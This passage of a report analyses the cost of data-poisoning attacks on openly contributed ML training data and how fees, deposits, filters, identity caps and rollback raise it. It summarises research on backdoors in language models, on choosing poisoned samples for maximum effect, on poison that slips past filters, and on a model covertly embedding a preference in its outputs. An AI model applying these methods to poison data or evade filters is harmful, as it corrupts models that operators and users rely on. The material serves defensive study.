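| 73,907 | 14 to 24 | 8% to 13% |
| 3,820 | Fewer than 1 | None |

On the largest dataset, 5% of the labels is 8,040. Cutting that by 30% leaves about 5,600, so at $1 a label the attack would cost about $5,600 instead of $8,040.

That saving made the attack less effective. On the largest dataset, the attacker paid for 30% fewer labels, but the cheaper version made the smallest model's answers only 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack. On the two larger models, the cheaper version had more than three quarters of the original's effect.

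The theory also assumes that the attacker has the whole labelled dataset and knows how the reward model represents each answer. An outside annotator might not have this information, but anyone can read the data and weights of a model on a public blockchain. An operator whose samples far outnumber the features could allow for such an informed attacker by reducing the poison count measured with an ordinary label-flipping attack by about a third.

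### Spending on computing instead of samples

An attacker who writes whole samples has more to choose from. *Pick Your Poison*, a September 2026 study, tested how much the choice matters when the number of poisoned samples is fixed. It fine-tuned an open language model with 8 billion parameters on 100 or 200 clean samples and two to five poisoned ones, which were chosen from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. Across three backdoors, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which candidates were used.

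To find a good combination, the attacker trains the model with one set of poisoned samples, measures the result and tries another. The table gives the average success rate over the three backdoors.

| How the attacker chose the samples | Training runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | – | 24% |
| At random, keeping the best set | 1,500 | 56% |
| With software that predicts which sets will work | 1,500 | 77% |
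| With the same software | 3,000 | 81% |

The paper's estimate for the cost of computing is roughly $75 to $150. A run took about three minutes, so 1,500 runs would take about 75 hours and cost about $150 at $2 an hour.

This money belongs in F, because the attacker pays it once however many samples the attack needs. Suppose better selection let someone plant a backdoor with 125 samples instead of 250. At $4.65 a sample, the attacker would spend $150 on computing to save about $580. At 3 cents a sample, the same computing would save less than $4, so it would not be worth buying. A high submission price therefore gives attackers a reason to search for better samples, which offsets part of the increase in the cost of an attack. The halving is only an assumption, because the study kept the number of samples fixed and did not measure how many better selection saves.

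The search also works when it is run on a smaller scale than the real attack. Software trained on the short runs chose sets for longer runs, which had 900 or 1,000 clean examples and five to nine poisoned ones. These sets succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 28% for random sets.

More clean data made the results less predictable. Doubling the clean data while keeping the same poisoned samples cut the attack's success rate to zero when the model processed all the data before each update. When the model updated after each small batch, as is usual, the rate still reached up to 71% in some runs. The experiments did not test the selected samples against filters.

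An operator who measures the poison count with a single random set of samples is likely to overestimate what an attack costs. Testing several hundred sets and keeping the most harmful one gives a better estimate, and this takes little compute for a small classifier that trains in seconds.

### What a filter adds to the price

If a filter lets through a fraction p of poisoned submissions, the attacker has to submit k / p of them to get k into the training set. The added cost depends on how much each rejected submission costs. The table uses the attack goal that requires 250 poisoned samples.

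| Poisoned samples that pass | Submissions needed | Cost if every submission costs $4.65 | Cost if a rejected one costs only the 40-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | $1,160 | $1,160 |
| 50% | 500 | $2,330 | $1,260 |
| 10% | 2,500 | $11,600 | $2,060 |
| 2% | 12,500 | $58,100 | $6,060 |

A filter that stops 98% of poisoned samples makes the attack 50 times as expensive if rejected contributors pay as much as accepted ones. If they pay only the fee, the attack costs about five times as much. If they pay nothing, the attacker only has to spend more time submitting.

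Filters can reach such rates in tests. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for recordings of spoken commands. In most scenarios it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean ones. In one test it removed 99%, which left 54 poisoned recordings out of about 5,400. A few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack success rate, while ordinary accuracy stayed near 95%. With a 99% filter in place, an attacker has to submit about a hundred times as many poisoned recordings to get the same number through, and one who can pay for them may still succeed.

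The same filter would be more reassuring against an attack on overall accuracy, because that attack depends on the poisoned share of the remaining data. If the filter passes 2% of 500 poisoned reviews and 92% of 9,500 honest ones, 10 of the remaining 8,750 reviews are poisoned, or 0.11%.

Honest contributors can also lose money, since a filter may reject 8% of honest data. With 25,000 honest samples, that means 2,000 wrong rejections, which would cost them $10,000 if each one forfeited a $5 deposit. Some filters reject more. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, methods that work without trusted labels or examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

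Operators can instead try to remove a backdoor from the finished model, but this can also harm a model that has no backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight removal methods to image classifiers trained with almost no poisoned images. Seven of the methods lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually wrecked the model.

### Attackers who know about the filter

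The multiplier assumes that p stays the same however many samples the attacker submits. That is reasonable for an attacker who submits ordinary poisoned samples without testing them first. An attacker who can test samples on a copy of the filter can submit only those that pass, which brings p close to 1. The multiplier is then also close to 1, and the main extra cost is the testing.

Past attacks suggest this is realistic. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter, notes that adaptive attackers have repeatedly suppressed whatever feature a filter looked for without losing attack success. An attacker may not need to know which filter is in use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested poison designed to look inconspicuous in general against models that predict a number rather than a category. The poison got past existing defences, and in some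 cases the defended model performed worse than an undefended one.

The hardest test of this kind is *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026). They had one language model write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a target such as the United Kingdom, then deleted every answer in which they could detect the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped this. One defence used a language model that was given the exact details of the attack and its target, and another paraphrased every answer.

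That attack is hard to filter, but it would be expensive in an open system. Its success depended on the share of poisoned data: 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Most of the other tests used only poisoned training data. An attacker who needed a 40% share alongside 25,000 honest samples would have to get about 16,700 poisoned ones accepted, which would cost $77,500 at $4.65 each. With 250,000 honest samples, the cost would be $775,000. Draganov and colleagues did not look for the smallest share that works on every target, so these sums show how the cost grows with the dataset, not the minimum an attacker would pay.

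Some filters compare submissions with a reference set of examples that the operator trusts, and an attacker may find it cheaper to poison that set. *SAGE* cites earlier tests in which five such filters failed when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned, which is fewer than ten examples in a set of 1,000. If the operator fills the set from public submissions that passed an earlier check, an attacker could poison it for less than $50, and the filter could then let every later submission through.

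An operator should therefore calculate the cost of the attack twice, once with the p measured on ordinary poisoned samples and once with p = 1. The operator should compare the lower figure with the budget of any attacker skilled enough to study the filter first.

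## Choosing a submission cost that honest contributors will pay

A higher price per submission makes an attack more expensive but drives away some honest contributors. If a new fee halves the number of poisoned samples but cuts the number of honest samples by three quarters, the poisoned share of the dataset goes up.

### The best flat fee

Suppose the operator charges a fee f and no deposit, and people submit n(f) honest samples at that fee. An attacker who spends a whole budget B buys k = B / f poisoned samples, so

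k / n = B / (f × n(f))

The denominator is the total amount that honest contributors pay. The ratio of poisoned to honest samples is therefore the attacker's spending divided by everyone else's, and the poison share is the attacker's share of all the money paid:

ε = B / (B + f × n(f))

The attacker's budget B is the same at every fee, so the poison share is lowest at the fee that brings in the most money from honest contributors. If the attacker always spends the whole budget, it adds the same amount to total receipts at every fee, so total receipts peak at that fee too. The operator can therefore find the fee by tracking total receipts, without knowing B or recognising the attacker.

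The following example is an illustration, with an invented response to the fee. Suppose 100,000 honest reviews would arrive if submission were free, and

n(f) = 100,000 × e^(−f/2)

Each extra dollar then drives away about 39% of the remaining honest reviews. The attacker has $10,000.

| Fee | Honest samples | Honest payments | Poisoned samples | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 95,123 | $9,512 | 100,000 | 51% |
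| $0.50 | 77,880 | $38,940 | 20,000 | 20% |
| $1 | 60,653 | $60,653 | 10,000 | 14% |
| $2 | 36,788 | $73,576 | 5,000 | 12% |
| $4 | 13,534 | $54,134 | 2,500 | 16% |
| $8 | 1,832 | $14,653 | 1,250 | 41% |

The best fee is $2, where a 1% increase would drive away 1% of the honest samples. An operator can look for this fee by trying small changes. Raising the fee from $1 to $1.10 increases total payments from honest contributors if it drives away fewer than about 9% of honest samples. On this curve it would drive away about 5%, so the operator should raise the fee.

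The share changes little near its lowest point. It is only two percentage points higher with a $1 fee than with a $2 fee, and the $1 fee keeps 65% more honest data, so many operators would prefer the lower fee.

Even the best fee leaves this attacker with 12% of the data. To get the share down to 5%, honest contributors would have to pay $190,000 in total. That is more than two and a half times the peak in the table, so no flat fee can raise it from these contributors.

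The result also depends heavily on how people respond to the fee. If honest samples fell as e^(−2f) instead, the best fee would be 50 cents and the poison share would be 35%. An operator who charged $2 on the wrong assumption would get a poison share of 73%.

Raising the fee can reduce the share of poisoned data and still make the model less accurate, because losing honest data increases sampling error. In the earlier example of an average, honest values have a standard deviation of 1 and poisoned values lie one unit away. Against an attacker with only $100, the total error is lowest at a fee of about 75 cents, where it is 0.0043. At $2 it is 0.0054, because the loss of honest data adds more error than the reduction in poisoned data removes.

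### Attacks that need a fixed number of samples

If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, regardless of how much honest data there is, raising the fee always makes the backdoor more expensive. The operator can then set the fee just high enough that the attacker can't afford that many samples. The next table uses the same response curve and a backdoor that needs 250 samples.

| Attacker's budget | Fee that exhausts it at 250 samples | Honest samples left |
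|---|---|---|
| $250 | $1 | 60,653 |
| $500 | $2 | 36,788 |
| $1,000 | $4 | 13,534 |
| $2,000 | $8 | 1,832 |
| $10,000 | $40 | None |

A fee can therefore keep out an attacker who has a few hundred dollars without sacrificing too much honest data. But a fee high enough to keep out an attacker with $10,000 would drive away all the honest contributors first.

If an attack targets a word that honest reviewers also use, the honest reviews containing that word counteract it. Suppose one honest review in 1,000 contains a slang word. The best fee is still $2, because the number of honest samples is divided by 1,000 at every fee. But at $2, only about 37 honest reviews contain the word, and the attacker can afford to submit 5,000 reviews.

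### Charging honest contributors less than attackers

A refundable deposit separates the two prices. If h is the expected cost of an honest sample and c that of a poisoned one, the poison share becomes

ε = B / (B + c × n(h))

With the 40-cent fee, $5 deposit and 85% accurate model used earlier, a submission costs the attacker $4.65 on average (c) and an honest contributor $1.15 (h). The table compares this scheme with flat fees of $4.65 and $1.15, for the attacker with $10,000.

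| Charge | Honest samples | Poisoned samples | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $1.15 | 56,270 | 8,696 | 13% |
| Flat fee of $4.65 | 9,778 | 2,151 | 18% |
| 40-cent fee and $5 deposit | 56,270 | 2,151 | 3.7% |

Raising the deposit to $13 reduces the poison share only from 3.7% to about 2.7%. It also eliminates 45% of the honest data, because honest contributors lose deposits too when the model is wrong.

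These figures assume that people respond to their expected loss. Someone who has never used a blockchain may treat the full $5.40 requested as the price. If every honest contributor did so, only 6,721 honest samples would arrive and the poison share would be 24%, twice as high as with the best flat fee. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that newcomers may not be used to deposits. They suggest that a third party could hide the deposit by submitting data for newcomers.

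The advantage of a deposit depends on how well the system detects bad data. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026), which analyses payments for computing work, derives the stake that makes honest effort worthwhile. Weaker detection requires a larger stake, which makes it harder for honest people to take part. If a backdoor causes the attacker's deposits to be refunded, the operator should count only the 40-cent fee as the attacker's cost.

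### Payments for people who want to be paid

An operator can pay for good data instead of charging everyone. Much of the theory assumes that contributors are self-interested, meaning they dislike effort and cheat only when they gain from it, unlike a poisoner who accepts a loss.

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, make the self-interested assumption. A statistician asks workers for measurements, and workers who put in more effort make smaller errors. The statistician can't observe the effort or the true value, so the payment depends on a prediction made from everyone else's reports:

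payment = base − rate × (report − prediction)²

Cai and colleagues prove that, at the right rate, each worker has one best level of effort whatever the others do, and it is the level the statistician wants. The base is then just high enough for the expected payment to cover the worker's effort.

For example, suppose a worker who spends x dollars of effort has an error variance of 1/x, and the prediction has an error variance of 0.1. If the statistician wants $2 of effort, the rate is 4 and the base is $4.40. A worker who spends $2 of effort then expects to receive $2, while one who spends $1 expects to receive nothing.

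The proof holds only if errors average zero, so it doesn't cover anyone who pushes the estimate in one direction. The squared penalty would make such an attack expensive if it used a few large lies, but not if it used many small ones. At a rate of 4, one report that is off by 10 units costs the attacker $400. A hundred reports that are each off by one unit cost the same in total but add up to ten times the error. If attackers shift the prediction by one unit, each honest worker also expects $4 less, and so pays $2 instead of receiving $2.

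A single price also doesn't account for differences in what data costs people to collect. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) designs contracts that reward contributors with models of varying accuracy. The coordinator doesn't know anyone's costs, so it offers a menu of contracts in which people who supply more data get a more accurate model. In one simulation with ten participants, the most expensive data cost 500 times as much as the cheapest. The participants with the highest costs still joined, each supplying 104.3 units at a cost of 0.5 per unit and receiving a model worth 52.2, which just covered the expense.

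These participants may lie about their costs, but Wang and colleagues do not consider malicious data. Their contracts measure contributions by amount, so someone who fabricated data for almost nothing would look like the most efficient supplier and receive the best model. This reward would not work for a public classifier anyway, because everyone already has the model for free.

### Payment schemes that include malicious contributors

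Buyukates, He and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain*, do allow for attackers. Participants train copies of a model on their own data and submit the results. To measure someone's contribution, the system combines a random subset of these models, then removes that person's and records the change in accuracy. Each participant who passes the filter receives

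fixed payment + bonus pool × own contribution / all positive contributions

A negative contribution counts as zero. If any model has changed abruptly since the previous round, the filter removes every model whose distance from the average is more than one standard deviation above the typical distance. If honest distances follow a bell curve, this cutoff also removes about 16% of honest participants.

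In tests with eight participants, the filter detected every attack. It removed all the poisoned models in three of four settings and was 90% accurate in the fourth, a backdoor attack on a logistic regression model. But the attacks were conspicuous. Some participants submitted random models, and the backdoor attacker enlarged the model's weights to dominate the average. The filter also assumes that most participants in the first round are honest, and an attacker could use Sybil identities to outnumber them. Rejected participants aren't paid, but they don't lose a deposit either, so an attacker who doesn't want the reward loses only the cost of taking part.

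*FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) bases payments on a cautious estimate of each contribution and reduces them for duplicates, split identities and signs of poisoning. In a test with a malicious contributor, accuracy was 7.5 to 8.1 points higher than under three other payment rules, and the system selected none of the contributors trying to game it. Selecting contributors matters more than reducing payments when an attacker is willing to lose money.

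Reputation can also affect payment, as in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*. The paper's simulation calculated contribution scores with formulas instead of training a model. Malicious participants who sent nothing useful soon lost their reputation, and the system identified 12 of the 15 by the eighth round. Those who faked high contributions went undetected and at first earned more than honest participants.

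Over all 90 rounds, the 85 honest participants together earned 8.38 times as much as the 15 malicious ones, or only about one and a half times as much per person. The paper's formula for the best contract assumes that nobody breaks the rules, so an operator cannot use it to work out what stake would deter a poisoner.

### Caps and identity checks

Harris and Waggoner's simplest proposal has no deposit or reward money. Like Wikipedia, it relies on volunteers, who may receive points and badges. An operator who charges little or nothing needs some other limit on how much one person can submit.

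A cap on submissions per account does this only if accounts are hard to get. If an account costs a and allows m submissions, a poisoned sample costs

c = f + a / m

An identity check, such as requiring a phone number, can cost an attacker far more than an honest contributor, because an honest person usually has a number already and an attacker has to buy hundreds. A deposit can have the same effect, but it requires someone to judge the data.

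Suppose submission is free and the 100,000 honest reviews come from 50,000 people who write one each and 1,000 enthusiasts who write 50 each. Each account needs a phone number, which costs the attacker $3. Selvam and colleagues used this price for Community Notes.

| Rule | Honest samples | Poisoned samples for $10,000 | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews per account | 60,000 | 33,333 | 36% |
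| One review per account | 51,000 | 3,333 | 6% |
| One review per account, and a third of honest people refuse the check | 34,000 | 3,333 | 9% |

The phone check does better than the best flat fee when the cap is strict, even if many people refuse the check, but it does much worse when the cap is loose. A strict cap discards nearly all of the enthusiasts' reviews, which may be the most useful.

Caps on money also depend on identity. The reputation scheme counts a participant's stake only up to three times the average, to stop rich participants from dominating the rewards. Someone with ten times the average stake can avoid this limit by dividing it among ten accounts. A cap on the number of records also doesn't limit the effect of each one, since 16 records were enough to move the result in Kim's smoking study.

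A registration fee is a poor substitute for a cost on each submission unless the number of submissions per account is capped. With a $10 fee, an honest contributor pays $10 to submit one correction, while an attacker who submits 1,000 samples from the same account pays only 1 cent per sample. *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people who volunteer to help run a blockchain. In its model, registration alone is never worthwhile for the group because it adds a cost without making success more likely.

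### What is known about honest participation

No published study seems to have measured how a submission fee changes the amount of honest training data. The closest evidence is *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), which used 136 natural experiments in which online communities suddenly began requiring accounts. It started from the expectation that the requirement would reduce both good and bad contributions, and concluded that the requirement involves a trade-off that earlier theory had neglected.

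This is a reason to test even a free identity check before relying on it. It doesn't provide a value for n(f), because people who create an account give up time and some privacy rather than money. People who correct a film classifier for fun may also respond differently from people who hope to earn something.

### Delayed acceptance and rollback

An operator can hold back the data as well as the refund. In the design described in *MAGNET* (2026), reviewers called notaries check submitted training data during a challenge period. If nobody objects, the system confirms the record and distributes the registration fee. Contributors of bad data pay a penalty.

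Submission fees could pay for checking the submissions if they go to the operator and not to the blockchain. In the flat-fee example, the $2 fee brings in about $83,600 from 41,788 submissions, including the attacker's. Checking them at 25 cents each would cost about $10,400. If the checks removed 80% of the poisoned samples and 5% of the honest ones, the poison share would fall from 12% to 2.8%, much lower than any change in the fee alone could bring it.

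The disadvantage is that the model learns new words later. Honest contributors may also wait longer for their money. For their own scheme, Harris and Waggoner suggest a shorter wait when the model is confident that a label is right. This would suit most honest contributors, but it would also speed up refunds for an attacker whose backdoor already works.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model limits how long an attack lasts. If users notice a drop in accuracy and roll back within a week, an attacker who spends $10,000 corrupts the model for only a week, and would have to spend $520,000 to keep it corrupted for a year.

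Reverting to an earlier version of the model also discards the honest data submitted since then, unless someone recovers it. A user who loads an old version changes only their own copy. The contract still uses the corrupted model to determine refunds, so honest contributors can keep losing deposits.

### A procedure for choosing the cost

1. Decide which attacks matter, and measure the poison share or count at which each becomes unacceptable. Set a budget B for the attacker.
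2. Try several fees for short periods and record how many people submit data at each. Watch the quality as well as the quantity, because a fee may drive away the people with the most useful corrections.
3. For attacks that depend on the poison share, find the fee at which total payments peak and calculate the share there. If a lower fee also keeps the share acceptable, use the lower one.
4. For attacks that need a fixed count, divide B by that count. The fee must be higher than the result. Check how much honest data would remain.
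5. If no fee passes both tests, add a deposit, an identity check with a strict cap, or a review before training. Test each on real contributors, since all of them can reduce honest participation.
6. Repeat the calculation for an attacker who recovers every deposit and passes every filter. If that attacker can still afford the attack, limit contributions to people the operator has chosen, or keep the model away from decisions where the attack would do serious harm.
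7. Measure again when transaction fees, exchange rates or the number of contributors change.
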